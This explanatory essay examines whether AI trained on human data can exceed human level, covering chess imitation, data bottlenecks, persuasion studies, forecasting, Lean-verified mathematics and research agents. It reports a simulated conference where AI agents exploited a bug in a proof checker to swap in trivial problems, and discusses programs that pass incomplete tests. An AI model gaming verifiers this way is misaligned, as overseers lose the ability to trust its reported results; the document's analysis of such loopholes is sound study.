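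Suppose 40 out of 100 players find the right move in some position and the other 60 make many different mistakes. A model that copies their proportions plays the right move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move plays it every time. But if the 60 share a bias, as in the parcel example, and all make the same mistake, the second model makes that mistake every time.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because better players make less varied mistakes. A crowd of 1,000-rated players may resemble one 1,500-rated player with random errors added, but a crowd of 1,500-rated players doesn't resemble one 2,000-rated player. In common positions, moves varied less in the games with the higher rating limit, which fits this explanation. The models were small and weren't shown the board, so their own limitations may also have mattered.

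An imitator's ceiling can therefore be well above its best teacher's level, but a rating of 1,500 is still far below a master's. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how varied the teachers have to be. They invented a world of people and places and simulated experts who wrote about it. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts were right about any given fact, while the others spread their mistakes over many wrong answers, so the right answer was usually the most common.

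Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also simulated specialists. A model could be highly accurate even when each specialist knew only a small fraction of the facts, as long as there were enough of them and they mostly wrote about what they knew. But in both experiments, at least some of the experts already knew what the model learned.

### Whether an imitator can discover what nobody knows

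*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, in the If Anyone Builds It online supplement to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, uses a thought experiment about the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for years without discovering the laws that govern them. In the thought experiment, a system is trained on everything written up to 1601 and has to predict what Brahe would write down for Mars each night. Brahe's knowledge doesn't limit the system's score, because the position of Mars determines what he records. The better the system understands planetary motion, the better it will predict his entries.

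Cunningham adds that the wording of a question could then matter. An imitator asked where Venus will be on 16 June should give an astronomer's answer. It might give a more accurate one if asked to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", because it would be predicting an observation instead of an opinion.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same thought experiment to suggest the opposite. They imagine training a current type of model on a vast amount of text that contains only the science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could derive general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. A system that has learned from human concepts may be very good at recombining them but unable to form new ones, a possible limit they call the abstraction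 barrier.

The two thought experiments are compatible, because predicting Mars is a much smaller step than discovering relativity. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets fairly well by combining circles, without a law of gravitation, and a trained model could find a similar shortcut. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Training on predictions can reward a discovery without guaranteeing that the system will make it.

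### What could replace human examples

A system can also stop imitating people and learn from the results of its own attempts. Go programs surpassed their human teachers by playing against themselves, but most work has no simulator to show whether an attempt succeeded. In 2026, researchers disagreed about how much AI progress would slow when human examples were no longer good enough to learn from.

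*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, defines the "human-quality ceiling" as the best data that developers can easily obtain from human work. Below this ceiling, developers can improve their training data by filtering out bad text, paying specialists to demonstrate their work, or having a model rebuild software that people have already written. Above it, they have to create examples better than any that exist. For instance, a model could spend a long time on a problem, and its successor could then learn to reach the same answer quickly.

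Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. A verifier, a procedure that checks answers reliably and with little effort, would then serve the same purpose as the automatic score in a game.

Another disadvantage is what Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Current models can work with existing AI methods partly because people have written millions of explanations and examples of them. When an AI system invents a new method, nobody has written about it yet. A model might therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on the ones it invents.

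In Forethought's account, these data problems slow progress but don't prevent it from speeding up over time. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and the lack of human data makes each take 50% longer. They would then take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each would still take half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

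This assumes the handicap is about the same at every step. If it grew from 1.5 times to 3 and then 6, each improvement would take 18 months and progress would no longer speed up. Forethought's reason to expect a constant handicap is that every new method arrives without a body of human writing. That is plausible for methods a computer can test, but less so for messy tasks, where rare situations can make each further gain in reliability harder than the last.

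*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports both sides. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, expects data to cause a longer delay. He argues that AI research requires many skills that people learn through experience and rarely write down, such as choosing promising experiments and running huge computing clusters.

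Forethought suggests recording how people work. If 1,000 people in each job wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would collect about 300 years of experience per job. Reed considers a similar plan for the chip manufacturer TSMC, in which employees would also narrate their work. He thinks the recordings would take months to collect, the first attempt to use them would fail, and researchers would then need time to learn how to use this new kind of data. Such delays could add several years.

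Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI developers, says his work already depends on scarce human experts. To train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, for example, he needs people who are very good at attacking models. He warns that if developers try to produce such tasks too quickly, "you'll just produce slop".

Tom Davidson of Forethought replies to this kind of objection by distinguishing what a system has learned from how it learns. AlphaZero's learning method worked for both chess and Go, even though a network that plays chess can't play Go. A learning method that AI researchers develop on digital tasks may therefore also work in a hospital or a factory, and might need only as much experience there as a person does. Learner drivers show that such efficient learning is possible in principle. The two sides mostly disagree about whether AI systems would find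 such a method in months or in decades.

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that might slow or stop progress beyond human level. Only some of them give a reason to expect trouble near that level in particular:

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | Possible way around it | Tied to human level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Good new training data runs out | Simulations and data that AI systems generate | Partly |
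| Economics and resources | Money, chips or energy can't keep growing | More efficient systems and higher revenue | No |
| Limits of neural networks | Current methods aren't sufficient | New methods | No |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | AI systems that do research | No |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems can't form new concepts | Learning from direct interaction with the world | Yes |
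| Evaluation problem | Nobody can score work that is better than human work | AI systems that help with scoring | Yes |
| Deliberate slowdown | Governments or developers limit progress | Competition between companies and countries | No |

The data wall depends only partly on how well humans perform, because developers can run out of text whatever its quality. Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can also make the model worse. Genewein and colleagues think that giving a model extra thinking time could solve this problem, because it could then produce better answers than usual for the next model to learn from.

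The evaluation problem may be harder to avoid, because systems can learn to exploit faulty scoring. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace the problem with a trivial one, and other agents copied the trick. Some agents objected and organised a boycott but had no power to stop the others. A verifier removes the need for human examples only if it has no such loophole, and stronger systems will search for loopholes more thoroughly.

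### Tasks that leave little room above people

If people already perform as well as a task allows, even a perfect learner can't do better. For example, nobody, however intelligent, can guess fair coin tosses correctly more than 50% of the time in the long run.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The best strategy is to guess heads every time, which is right 70% of the time. Someone who guesses heads on a random 70% of tosses is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A machine could beat that person by 12 percentage points, but no improvement would take it past 70%, so its accuracy would level off even if its developers had made no mistake.

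The limit depends on what the guesser can observe. A guesser with a camera that measured a coin's speed and spin in the air might predict how it would land, but that would be a different task because the guesser would have more information. Extra thought doesn't help when the prediction requires information that nobody has collected yet.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that many important tasks leave little room to outperform trained people. Narayanan sorts the limits on human ability into computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing) and limits of knowledge (as in medical research). More computing helps most directly with computational limits, but "most tasks aren't like chess", according to his presentation.

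Narayanan and Kapoor made this testable with two predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple software tools. They expected the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. The forum essay *ai is not normal technology* argues that such predictions have already been proved wrong or soon will be.

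Newman, the software engineer who wrote about the hidden obstacles in driving, doubts that people are close to the limit at anything. In Am I Stronger Yet's *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, he starts with arithmetic, where a cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. His explanation, which Alexander also considered, is that brains didn't evolve for such tasks.

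Newman thinks chess suits people better because brains are fairly good at the patterns it involves. But it also rewards examining thousands of possible move sequences, which brains do badly. He suspects that other kinds of intellectual work are like this too, and that people look good at them only until someone finds a different way to do them. He allows that human ability in scientific research might be close to a universal limit, but he sees no evidence that it is.

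Newman makes a strong argument against the idea that human brains are the best possible, since evolution didn't select them for running research programmes. But the argument doesn't address the point about missing information. A medical researcher could be far from the limit of intelligence, but both the researcher and a machine would still have to wait ten years to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks.

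### AI persuaders against debaters and fundraisers

Persuasion looks like a good candidate for an intrinsic limit, because the human audience decides who has won. Cunningham reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found that text from language models was about as persuasive as text by average people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since compared AI systems with much stronger opponents.

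British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it:

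| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
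| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had good reason to try hard, since they chose the issues themselves and the best of them could win £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

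The AI systems also beat the best individuals, which corresponds to Cunningham's strong grade. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 4 points below the AI estimate. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the persuader's group.

Most of the advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human speed and length, they did no better than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

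The limit reduced the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims closely tracked the shift in opinion, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. The experiment didn't vary the number of claims separately from speed and length, so it doesn't prove that the claims caused the shift.

This resembles Newman's account of chess. The AI systems don't appear to choose their arguments better than a champion debater does, but they can present many more. The advantage might be smaller in speech, since a person talking for 95 seconds says more than 200 words.

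The same results suggest how much room is left. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points for each doubling. If that rate held, another 2.6 points would take about 74 claims, or one every 11 seconds in a 14-minute conversation. At some point the limit becomes the reader's attention, which a faster computer can't increase. People who already agree also have less room to move on a 100-point scale. The AI systems' lead was 8.7 points among people fairly opposed to the policy (the 25th percentile of initial agreement) and 3.7 among people fairly supportive (the 75th).

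In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more than the control group, and those who talked to an AI system gave about 21p more. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Neither effect on donations was detectable about four and a half months later. The effects on political opinion also mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, leaving the AI systems ahead by only 1.5 points.

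The findings count against the idea that trained people are close to the limit of persuasion, at least in writing. They don't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing your mind about a policy isn't acting against your own interests, and for most people neither is giving a few pence to charity. To test the prediction directly, researchers would have to try to persuade participants to do something that harms them.

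The timing fits Kling's bet quite well. Language models went from about average in 2023 to beating champion debaters by 2026. The three years are approximate because the earlier studies mostly tested single pieces of text instead of conversations. When their messages are the same length and written at the same speed, however, the AI systems have only matched the best people.

### How much room forecasting leaves

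Forecasting combines irreducible uncertainty with a strong human comparator. Researchers often score a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is called the Brier score, and lower is better. If an event's best possible probability, given everything knowable at the time, is *p*, and a forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

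$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

No forecaster can reduce the first term, which is 0.21 for an event with a probability of 70%. Someone who forecasts 60% adds only 0.01, so even a perfect machine would improve that person's score by less than 5%. A small difference in scores can therefore represent a large share of the improvement still possible.

A machine has even less room to improve on a team, because people can use the first of Cunningham's mechanisms themselves. Suppose nine forecasters make independent errors of about 15 percentage points around the right probability. These errors add an average of 0.0225 to each forecaster's score, but only 0.0025 to the score of their average forecast. A machine could clearly beat each forecaster but barely beat the group. If the forecasters all shared a bias, such as overestimating the chance of dramatic events, the machine would have more room to improve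 on the group.

Small differences also take many questions to confirm. With these numbers, even a perfect forecaster would need about 160 independent questions to show a lead of two standard errors (the usual threshold for ruling out luck) over a typical member of the group, and about 1,350 to show the same lead over the group's average. Luck can therefore play a large part in winning one season of a public contest such as the Metaculus Cup, whether the winner is a person or a program.

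Narayanan and Kapoor's example of elections would take especially long to test. The number of important elections each year is limited, and their results are not independent, since a polling error in one state or country often appears in its neighbours too. A machine could be better than a good human team for years before there were enough results to show it. But a lead that takes more than a thousand questions to detect might not be what Narayanan and Kapoor meant by meaningfully outperforming people.

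## Mathematics, programming and research: checkable parts and messy wholes

A computer can check some mathematical proofs as soon as they are written, while a forecaster may wait months to learn whether a prediction was right. General-purpose language models now do both checkable and messy work, and comparing one model's results on each helps to show how much the task itself matters. The task's effect is harder to isolate when comparing chess programs with self-driving cars, because they also differ in design, hardware and developers. If the same model solves an open mathematical problem but writes an unconvincing research paper, its design and computing power can't explain the difference. Its training might, because developers can most easily train a model on work that a computer can score.

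### How a verifier scores open-ended work

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a proof be scored like a game, even though proofs can take any form and run to any length. The writer states the theorem and every step of the argument in code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The closest equivalent in ordinary programming is a test suite, a set of inputs with the results that the program should give. Unlike a Lean proof, which covers every case of the theorem, a test suite checks only the inputs somebody thought of.

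Some unsolved problems have simpler checks. *FrontierMath*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes open problems for which mathematicians have written checking programs. One is to find a curve with a rare combination of properties. Nobody knows of such a curve, but a program can quickly test any that a model proposes.

A typical form of reinforcement learning on such scores works like this:

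1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a score *r*, which is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training program subtracts the average score of the group from each attempt's score. For attempt *i* out of *k*, the result is $A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j$.
4. It adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive *A* become more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely, and then moves on to other problems.

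If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempts get +0.75 and the others −0.25. But if all eight fail, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, while one that solves it 0.01% of the time has a 0.6% chance. Self-play always provides an opponent of about the right strength, but in mathematics developers have to find problems that are hard enough for the model to learn from but easy enough for it to solve occasionally.

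On the Lean community forum (2025), Justin Asher compared two ways of using Lean for training. Earlier research groups had computers translate many problems into Lean and trained search programs on them, much as AlphaZero learned Go. Newer groups taught language models to write Lean so that the models could check their steps as they worked. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early Lean system that could solve a variety of high-school competition problems. Its successors have moved on to problems that professional mathematicians couldn't solve.

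### Wei's claim and its limits

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. For example, you can check a finished sudoku in moments, even though solving it takes a long time. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Writing an essay can take less time than verifying every fact in it, and a scientist can spend an afternoon coming up with a hypothesis that takes years to test.

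His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually master every task that is both solvable and easy to check. A Chinese summary by NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, lists his five conditions for easy checking:

- There is an objectively right answer.
- Each check takes seconds.
- A computer can check many answers at once.
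- The score closely tracks the real quality of the answer.
- The score can rank answers, instead of only passing or failing them.

Driving meets the first condition, since people can usually judge objectively whether a car has crashed, but crashes are too rare to give a quick score. People can also help a task meet the conditions by preparing materials such as an answer key for an exam or a test suite for a program.

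Wei's claim fits the history of games but is hard to refute, because if AI failed at an easily checked task, a defender could say the task wasn't solvable. The claim is also little help in predicting when AI will solve a task. A system can learn from a score only if it reaches correct answers often enough.

A test suite can be incomplete. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, but tests only whether the numbers in the result are in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes. If the programmer adds a test that the result has the right length, a program that returns a list of zeros of that length passes. A person who wanted the job done would be unlikely to write either program, but training a system only to pass the tests does not discourage such programs. Tests that catch honest mistakes may therefore be inadequate for training.

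Lean has far fewer gaps, though using it safely takes care. Epoch AI checks submitted proofs with Comparator, a program designed to withstand deliberate cheating. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Comparator runs the submission in isolation and checks that it proves exactly the stated theorem, relies only on permitted assumptions and passes the Lean kernel. Someone still has to check that the Lean statement expresses the theorem mathematicians care about.

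A formal proof can also be far longer than an ordinary one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a problem that had been open for nearly 80 years. The written proof took 18 pages, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the written proof could cite.

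### Mathematics that a computer can check

Models solved less than 2% of the original FrontierMath problems when Epoch AI introduced the benchmark. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, the hardest group, and the best model at launch solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43.

The two sets differ because the June 2026 correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but that can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the early model failed all of them, its score on the sound ones would have been only about 9%.

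An expert wrote each problem on this test and supplied its answer, so Astra has almost matched a team of experts who each answer only the problems they wrote. A single mathematician would be unlikely to do that well across so many fields. The experts also made mistakes, and many of the problems needed correcting. OpenAI paid for the creation of Tiers 1 to 4, though Epoch runs the newer collection of open problems independently.

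Epoch AI built another test from problems that nobody had solved, because problems with known answers can't show whether a model can do research. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős, and in August 2026 he chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting that were still open. He judged that a person who solved any of them could publish the solution in a high-level journal. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that five models got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write complete Lean proofs or disproofs without internet access.

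A pre-release version of Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | none |

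All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The verifier makes so many attempts worthwhile because it immediately identifies a success among many failures. If a mathematician had to read 172 plausible but wrong proofs to find a right one, the mathematician's time would be the main expense.

Nobody had solved any of the 68 problems when Astra started, so its 3% score doesn't mean that it is a weak mathematician. A mathematician who spent 72 hours on each would probably have solved none. Astra beat everyone who had tried the two problems it solved, and its 66 failures don't show that it is worse than people, who had failed on those problems too. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, and many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

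### What the October manuscripts establish

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 sets of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each set answers one problem, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems.

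There is no human figure to compare that rate with, and it is weak evidence of how the model would do on an arbitrary open problem. OpenAI has not published the thousands of problems on which the model failed. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself, because they are so specialised. If it did, its success rate may be inflated, as a person's would be if they could choose which 4,000 questions to attempt.

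According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 156 results have Lean proofs and the other 216 or so depend on human readers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious.

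OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) says that a wrong sign invalidated one paper's argument and that the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Seventeen corrected or withdrawn papers out of 722 is a low proportion, but it is a minimum, because few people can have read many of them carefully yet.

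Two other OpenAI announcements, in September and later in October, made bigger claims with varying degrees of verification:

| Claim | What outsiders could check by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether equations for moving fluids always behave well | A Lean proof, which doesn't match the written one |
| A disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on how fast any algorithm can solve certain puzzles | A written proof and a Lean version |
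| A proof of the Kakeya conjecture, on sets containing a needle pointing in every direction | A written proof |
| A proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics, rests on sound foundations | Nothing, since OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof |

Inc. Russia reports that three well-known specialists are coordinating the checks on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and that two of them helped formulate it in 1999. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the Yang–Mills proof and want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

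The Navier–Stokes mismatch shows that a claim can pass a sound verifier and still need human checking. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, a computer has checked only the proof in the code, and people still have to check the one in the paper.

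A proof checker also can't judge whether a result is new or important. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, with Lean proofs, that an early version of Astra had found for roughly $2,000 in total. Scientific American later reported complaints that the announcement of one result had overlooked two recent papers showing that people were still making progress on the problem. OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticized the company for not disclosing how many.

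A proof that passes a proof checker may still teach a person nothing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI slop and said that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Some AI-assisted work does meet the usual human standard. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that journals have accepted papers from the company Axiom, which pairs readable proofs with Lean versions.

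By 2026, machines were better than nearly all individual mathematicians at producing correct answers to hard, well-posed questions, and on some open problems they had done better than anyone. Mathematics also involves choosing worthwhile questions and explaining the answers, but neither has a verifier. The evidence on how well AI does these things is mostly mathematicians' praise and criticism.

### Programming and research as whole jobs

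Programming also combines parts that are easy to check with parts that are not. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 project in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. Translation is unusually easy to check, because developers can compare what the new program does with what the old one did. They have no finished version to compare against when they are deciding what a program should do.

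*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had set its programmers a target of doubling their output. Programmers there submit changes to the shared program as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before accepting. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times.

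The company kept up by having people review a smaller share of the work. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 of which had no human review, there are now 310, about 99 of which have none. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed therefore rose roughly ninefold, and the amount of unreviewed code rose by more because AI-written changes are larger.

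In the company study, reviewers accepted AI-written pull requests as often as others, but left about 9% more comments on them and took about 20% longer to accept them after the first human review. The equal acceptance rate is weak evidence of equal quality, because busy reviewers may let more faults through. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. The company study found more comments but no more rounds of revision, so the extra effort seems to take different forms in different places.

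Pull requests are still only part of the job. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads.

A simple bottleneck could produce numbers like these. Suppose coding makes up a share *c* of the work behind a release, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

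$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/2.8}$$

This equals 1.3 if *c* is about 36%. In that case, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. The 180% figure is the top of the range, so *c* may be larger. If AI only doubled coding speed, *c* would be 46%, and infinitely fast coding would raise releases by 86%. Coding activity is also an imperfect measure of speed, since programmers may submit more changes that each do less. Either way, the gains stay limited until deciding what to build, reviewing it and getting it ready for users also become faster.

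Research is a more direct test, because an agent can attempt the whole job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

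The standard is demanding because the judges were experts who had already answered the same question and may have preferred their own approach, and because conferences like NeurIPS reject most submissions. Two cases are also too few to estimate a success rate. Still, the agents succeeded at the engineering, which is the part a computer can most easily check, and then failed at the research, as Wei's claim would predict.

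### Ten steps at 95%

A system can be good at every step of a job and still usually fail at the whole job. Suppose a job has ten steps, the system gets each right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. With 100 steps, it falls to about 0.6%.

These figures assume that the system never notices a mistake. Suppose it catches a share *d* of its errors and tries those steps once more, again with a 95% chance of getting them right. It then gets each step right with a probability of 0.95 + 0.05 × *d* × 0.95:

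| Share of errors caught | Ten-step job | 100-step job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.6% |
| Half | 77% | 7% |
| 80% | 89% | 30% |
| All | 98% | 78% |

The system is equally skilled at the individual steps in every row, but the rows differ in how often a verifier flags its mistakes. Lean flags each faulty step in a proof immediately, so the model can try again, whereas a model that chooses an unpromising research question may get no sign of the mistake until somebody rejects the paper.

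Errors aren't always independent. If the system makes every mistake for the same reason, such as misreading the instructions, its ten steps may all succeed or fail together, and the whole job then has a 95% chance of success. Dependence can also make a job more fragile, as when one wrong sign invalidated three of OpenAI's papers.

The same arithmetic can make steady progress look like a stall followed by a jump. Suppose the system catches none of its errors, but its error rate per step halves every year, from 5% to 2.5%, 1.25% and 0.6%. Its success rate on the 100-step job then rises from 0.6% to 8%, 28% and 53%. Someone who measured only finished jobs would see almost no progress for a long time and then rapid improvement, even though the error rate per step had fallen at the same pace throughout.

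### Whether the whole is late or limited

This evidence could mean that AI is only a few years behind on messy work. Because the steps are chained, a small remaining weakness in the parts could account for a large one in the whole, and METR found no slower trend on its messier tasks. If so, agents a few generations after Opus 4.8 should be able to satisfy the judges that Kirgis and colleagues used.

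That prediction depends on the error rate continuing to fall in the steps without a verifier. Wei's conditions suggest it may fall more slowly there, because developers can train a model on millions of automatically scored proofs but can't ask researchers to judge millions of papers. A model might therefore keep getting better at the engineering but still be held back by its choice of research questions.

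The other reading is that AI's gains on parts of a job don't produce equal gains on the whole, at least while people do the rest. The company with too few reviewers and the small rise in software releases both fit this. But these studies measure teams in which AI has taken over one part of the job, so they are poor evidence about what would happen if AI could do the whole job. The limit given by the bottleneck formula holds only while the other steps take as long as before. The company was already handing more of its reviewing to AI, though it may have accepted worse code in return.

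The evidence on AI's ability favours a delay over a permanent ceiling, but it covers few jobs that are both long and messy. The limit on what the work achieves may be harder to remove. Producing software and proofs faster doesn't change what people want to download, how much time they have to use it, or how many proofs mathematicians can read.
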